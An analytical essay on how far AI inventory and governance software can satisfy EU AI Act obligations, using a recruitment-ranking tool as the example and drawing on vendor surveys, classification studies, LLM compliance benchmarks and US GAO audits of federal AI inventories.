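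The most useful figures for Collibra's marketing come from September 2025. In Collibra's announcement, 91% of respondents said their organisation was developing or rolling out AI agents, while fewer than half (48%) said it was establishing governance policies. The margin of error puts the second figure between about 42% and 54%, so the true share may not be below half. Some of the other respondents may also work at companies that already have policies and are no longer establishing them. In the same survey, 60% said they monitor AI for bias, fairness and transparency, and 52% said they conduct regular risk assessments and audits.

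SiliconANGLE overstated these survey findings when it covered the launch of Collibra's AI Command Center in May 2026. It reported that less than half of the companies experimenting with agents had "successfully established" governance policies, and concluded that a huge number of agents were running without clear ownership. The survey doesn't support that conclusion, because by Collibra's own account most of the organisations were still at an early stage of development.

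Collibra's February 2025 results also repeat four figures from its July 2024 survey, in almost the same words (Collibra, 2024). In both, 88% of respondents trusted their own company's approach to AI and 75% said it prioritised AI training, with 87% agreeing at large companies and 55% at small ones. Two separate samples could produce four identical results by chance, but it is more likely that someone copied the paragraph from the earlier announcement.

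## How much of the Act can an AI inventory satisfy?

The Act does not require private companies to keep a general list of the AI they build or use. Its duties apply to particular systems, and most of those duties concern how a system works or what people do with it. In practice, a company still needs some kind of inventory, because it cannot classify a system or train anyone to oversee it until it knows the system exists.

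If an employer rents a tool from a software vendor to rank job applicants, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Annex III lists recruitment as a high-risk use, and ranking people by their CVs is almost certainly profiling, which rules out the Article 6(3) exemption. Unless the tool qualifies for the relief given to older systems, the high-risk rules will apply to both companies from 2 December 2027.

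Listing the tool in the employer's inventory does not register it with the EU. The Commission runs a separate, mostly public database of high-risk systems, where the vendor must register itself and its tool before selling it. A city council that rents the tool must also register its use there, and may not use the tool if the vendor has failed to register it. A private employer that rents the tool does not have to register anything.

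### The vendor's duties

The table below sorts the vendor's main duties by how far a record in an inventory can go towards meeting them.

| Article | What the vendor must do | What a record can do |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify the tool's risks throughout its life, test the tool and reduce the risks | Organises evidence: it can list the risks and the measures taken |
| 10, data governance | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and check it for bias | Organises evidence: it can show where the CVs came from, but someone must examine them |
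| 11, technical documentation | Keep a current file with everything in Annex IV | Organises evidence: developers and testers produce most of the contents |
| 12, logging | Build the tool so that it logs events automatically | Cannot meet it: the tool itself must do the logging |
| 13, instructions | Make the rankings interpretable and explain the tool's accuracy and limits | Organises evidence: it can store the instructions |
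| 14, human oversight | Design the tool so that a recruiter can understand, overrule and stop it | Cannot meet it: this is a matter of design |
| 15, accuracy and security | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Cannot meet it: the tool needs testing and perhaps redesign |
| 17, quality management | Run a quality system with written procedures | Organises evidence: it can hold the procedures, but staff must follow them |
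| 43, conformity assessment | Check the tool against the requirements before sale | Organises evidence: the result depends on the tool |
| 47, declaration of conformity | Sign a declaration and keep it for ten years | Largely meets it, once the assessment is complete |
| 48, CE marking | Put the CE mark on the tool | Cannot meet it: the mark belongs on the product |
| 49, registration | Enter itself and the tool in the EU database | Organises evidence: it can supply the details, but the vendor must file them |
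| 72, monitoring after sale | Collect and analyse data on how the tool performs in use | Organises evidence: it can hold the plan and the results |
| 73, serious incidents | Report them to the authorities, normally within 15 days | Organises evidence: it can hold the report, but someone must notice the incident |

Keeping a record largely satisfies only one of these fourteen duties, the declaration, and the vendor may sign that only after doing the work the other duties require. For nine of the others, good records save time and make an audit easier.

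Documentation alone cannot satisfy Article 15. As *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) explains, the high-risk class is the only one with a direct legal duty of accuracy, and the Act requires an "appropriate level" without giving a number. The vendor must first decide what accuracy means for a ranking of job applicants. It could measure agreement with recruiters' past choices, but then a tool that copied their prejudices would score well. It could instead compare the rankings with how well the people hired later performed, but it would have no performance data on applicants who were not hired. An inventory can record which measure the vendor chose and why, but someone still has to test the tool and change it if the result is poor.

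Vendors of recruitment tools carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without an outside body. Honest internal records therefore matter more, because nobody else is likely to check the evidence before the tool goes on sale.

### The employer's duties

The employer has far fewer duties than the vendor, nearly all of them in Article 26. It never sees most of the vendor's technical file and does not have to reproduce it.

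| Article | What the employer must do | What a record can do |
|---|---|---|
| 26(1) | Use the tool as the vendor's instructions say | Cannot meet it: recruiters have to follow them |
| 26(2) | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | Cannot meet it: it can name them, but they have to do the job |
| 26(4) | Ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative | Organises evidence: it can link the tool to its data |
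| 26(5) | Monitor the tool, report risks and serious incidents, and stop using it if it appears dangerous | Organises evidence: people must spot the problem and act |
| 26(6) | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Cannot meet it: it can only say where the logs are |
| 26(7) | Tell staff and their representatives before using the tool on employees | Organises evidence: it can keep a copy of the notice |
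| 26(9) | Use the vendor's information in any data protection impact assessment it has to make | Largely meets it: the assessment is a document |
| 26(11) | Tell applicants that the tool helps to decide about them | Organises evidence: it can show what the employer told them |
| 27, if it applies | Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use | Largely meets it, if the answers are sound and the employer notifies the authority |

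A tidy inventory is probably most misleading about the duty of human oversight. It may list a trained recruiter as the overseer, but if that recruiter has 400 applications to get through by Friday and simply interviews the system's top ten, they provide very little oversight.

A questionnaire comes closest to satisfying the Act under Article 27, because the assessment required there consists of written answers about who the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and what happens if things go wrong. The article covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, so most private employers fall outside it. For example, a private hospital that provides public services would have to assess the ranking tool, but a furniture chain would not.

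### What Annex IV needs beyond a questionnaire

Annex IV requires the vendor's technical documentation to describe the system's architecture, the origin and preparation of its data, its performance for particular groups of people, its cybersecurity measures and the changes made during its life. The documentation must also include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Collibra's default questionnaires include questions on several of these subjects, but they collect descriptions, mostly from business, legal and data staff.

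*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) provides free templates that show how much more detail the file needs. It divides the Annex IV requirements among three documents. For the ranking tool, the data document would cover where the CVs came from, how the vendor cleaned them and who labelled them. The model document would cover training settings, test results and checks for bias. The application document would describe how the vendor installs and monitors the product and how a recruiter can intervene. Each completed version stays unchanged, so an auditor can reconstruct what the vendor knew on a given date.

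One worked example is a model that picks out people's silhouettes in photographs, which an online shop uses to estimate clothing sizes. Its documentation records that the model works well regardless of gender and skin tone but does slightly worse for some body shapes. Writing that entry required measuring the model's errors for each group. The vendor of a tool that ranks job applicants would need comparable results for groups such as older applicants or people with career breaks.

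Lucaj and colleagues also interviewed 15 people, mostly researchers and developers, about the templates. Thirteen did not know what documentation the Act requires. Some preferred the templates because they were more concrete and easier to fill in than questionnaires such as datasheets, a common format for describing datasets. Seven worried that the templates would overwhelm anyone who works on only one part of a system. Because the interviews collected opinions, they do not establish that a file built from the templates would satisfy an authority, but they suggest that the hard part is getting technical detail from the people who have it. According to the study, such details will mostly go unrecorded unless software captures them as developers code.

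### ServiceNow's templates

ServiceNow, a large business-software company that competes with Collibra in AI governance, documents assessments covering more of the Act than Collibra does. Its *Assessment templates reference* lists one template for deciding whether the Act applies, another for checking a high-risk system against the Act's requirements, and a third for the fundamental-rights assessment. Collibra's documentation describes only the first kind, in its EU AI Act Assessment.

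The conformity template is useful for a vendor because the self-assessment for recruitment tools is largely a structured review of the quality system and the technical file. The template still relies on evidence from elsewhere. Collibra supplies all the templates as drafts that an administrator must publish, and customers must write their own rules for turning answers in the general impact assessment into risks and controls.

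ServiceNow recommends doing a fundamental-rights assessment after a conformity assessment has identified "potential fundamental rights implications", which could also mislead an employer. Under the Act, the provider is responsible for the conformity assessment, and whether a deployer must do a fundamental-rights assessment depends on what kind of organisation it is and what it uses the system for. A private hospital that followed ServiceNow's order would start with an assessment that is its vendor's responsibility, and a furniture chain might do both assessments even though the Act doesn't require it to do either.

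ServiceNow says openly that it does not guarantee compliance, and it aims to deliver software updates for major legal changes within 18 months. For the Omnibus, published in July 2026, that period would end in January 2028, after the rules for recruitment tools begin. Updates that change only a template's content generally come sooner, and a published target at least helps customers plan.

### Can people and software classify systems correctly?

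An inventory's usefulness depends on how accurately the systems in it are classified, which takes judgement even with software. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that providers and deployers will still have to assess risks themselves, both when they classify a system and when they comply with the requirements.

The best-known figures on classification are now mainly of historical interest. *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in industry, classified 106 business systems under drafts of the Act. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, found one system that might be prohibited, and left the remaining 40% undecided. The analysis did not cover the Article 6(3) exemption, as appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* acknowledges. Human resources had by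 far the largest share of high-risk systems, at nine out of ten.

A newer study, appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), used the final Act, though not the Omnibus. Researchers used a language model and legal reviewers to classify 628 German AI start-ups by their riskiest product. They could not settle 69 cases (11%), compared with 40% in the earlier study, but the drop does not prove that the law has become clearer, because the samples and methods differ. Of the other 559 start-ups, 25% had a high-risk product, well above the 5% to 15% of AI applications that the Commission predicted in 2021. That share may be too high, because the researchers worked from public descriptions and again left out the exemption.

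Their examples show what a short inventory entry can leave out. Software that plans shifts from expected customer numbers may be low-risk, but it can easily become high-risk if it also uses the characteristics of individual employees, and the entry "shift planning tool" would describe both versions.

In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) studied employees using a questionnaire much like the ones governance software offers. They watched 11 people at a company with more than 100,000 staff apply it to their own AI projects, then let 67 others use it alone. Users struggled with terms such as "safety component" and with the product-safety laws in Annex I. When asked about prohibited practices, several considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for, and often misclassified it as a result. Some users who were unsure picked an answer and went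 on.

Only half of the ten observed users who gave feedback felt confident using the tool without help. The larger group of 67 rated access to an expert above every other form of support, but only six of them clicked on the expert's contact details. If a company puts a "contact legal" button in its questionnaire, people who need it may therefore not press it. Worked examples were more popular than the contact details, and the Commission's draft guidelines contain useful ones, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026).

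Our employer has an easier task than most of these users because Annex III explicitly lists recruitment. It will probably get the right answer if the person filling in the form says plainly that the tool ranks people. If they write "helps HR organise applications" instead, the employer may end up claiming the exemption.

Language models do fairly well on the same task, but the test scores probably overstate their ability. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores of 0.87 for recognising prohibited systems and 0.85 for high-risk ones. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases. A language model wrote each of the 339 test scenarios to fit a category chosen in advance, so they are probably easier to classify than real projects. The benchmark also defines limited risk partly by Article 10, even though that article applies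 to high-risk systems.

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) used a harder test of 110 open questions that experts had written or edited, based on the law before the Omnibus. It compared five purpose-built assistants with three general systems. Only two of the five consistently beat all three, mainly because their answers were more concise and their references more precise. Those two answered 89% and 90% of single questions fully correctly, compared with 89% for a general OpenAI model with a simple document search. Collibra was not among the three entrants that agreed to be named.

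Some of the errors would matter to a company that relies on such an assistant. One question described a contractor that adapts a vendor's AI system and launches it under its own brand. In 39 of 48 gradings, the answer failed to mention both the provider's and the deployer's duties. Other errors are debatable. One question asked whether a system that only structures or deduplicates information for an Annex III use is high-risk. The benchmark's correct answer was a flat "no", so "not necessarily" counted as wrong. Since a system that profiles people is always high-risk, "not necessarily" is arguably the better answer. Virgolin and colleagues accept that this criterion may partly reflect its writer's preference.

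### Do inventories list everything?

The best evidence on the completeness of AI inventories comes from the US government, because federal agencies must by law keep them. The AI Act does not require this of private companies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has checked the agencies' inventories several times.

The first large audit, GAO's *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023), covered about 1,200 current and planned uses at 20 agencies. Five agencies had given comprehensive information, and the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries. Two had listed things they later decided were not AI. GAO still found gaps in the next year's inventories from both Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. The Small Business Administration published no inventory for 2021 to 2024 and issued its first in March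 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*.

Keeping an inventory complete also gets harder as AI spreads. At 11 agencies, listed AI uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025).

The most detailed audit is of the tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) examined an inventory with 126 active uses as of June 2025 and found at least one quality problem in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked a status or a stage of development. One entry covered two separate programming tools.

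Some AI was missing altogether, including tools that criminal investigators used to gather online information and an identity-checking service from the contractor ID.me. IRS officials did not know that ID.me used AI. Our employer could easily make the same mistake with rented recruitment software. IRS procurement staff warned that a keyword search of contracts might not help much, because contracts describe the result the agency wants and often don't mention the technology. Collibra's scans would often miss rented software too.

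Other systems were listed very late. The IRS began work on a tool for spotting insider threats in November 2022 but did not list it until June 2025. A similar delay could cost a European company money. If our employer started using its ranking tool in November 2027 but registered it internally only in 2029, the inventory would be poor evidence that the tool qualifies for the relief given to older systems. The record should include both the date use began and the date of the entry.

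The causes at the IRS were mostly organisational. Staff did not realise the rules covered contracted AI, and the agency suspended its quality reviews after losing employees. Officials also said they would rather have a partial entry than none, which is also the reasoning behind Collibra's short registration form. GAO suggested making key fields compulsory at first submission. Software can easily enforce that, but it can't make managers report a tool they don't know contains AI.

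None of these audits shows how much AI goes unregistered in private companies. The IRS had lost many staff, and some of its uses of AI were secret. But it also had a legal duty, a dedicated governance team and outside auditors, while a typical company has no outside auditor looking for AI missing from its list.

### What the software can still contribute

Vendors of governance software can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that an employer can't assign an overseer to a ranking tool it doesn't know about. GAO itself calls a complete internal inventory a first step towards meeting the rules. Links between records also save work when the tool's vendor has to trace which products used a faulty batch of training CVs.

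Continuous checks could narrow the gap further. If software collected test results and logs directly from the ranking tool, it could alert the vendor when accuracy fell for one group of applicants, and the record would no longer depend on someone's memory. Products such as trail ML are meant to do this. More of the record would then be evidence for Articles 9, 15 and 72, but the vendor would still have to choose suitable tests and fix the tool.

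It is much less certain that such software makes companies more compliant. Schnitzer and colleagues knew of no published systematic analysis of how well online classification tools work. Their participants valued definitions and examples, but the study examined how people used the questionnaire and did not compare their accuracy with and without it. GAO's audits measured the quality of inventories, but not whether better inventories led to safer or more lawful AI. It is too early to test this directly for recruitment tools, because the high-risk rules do not yet apply to them and no authority has enforced those rules against anyone.
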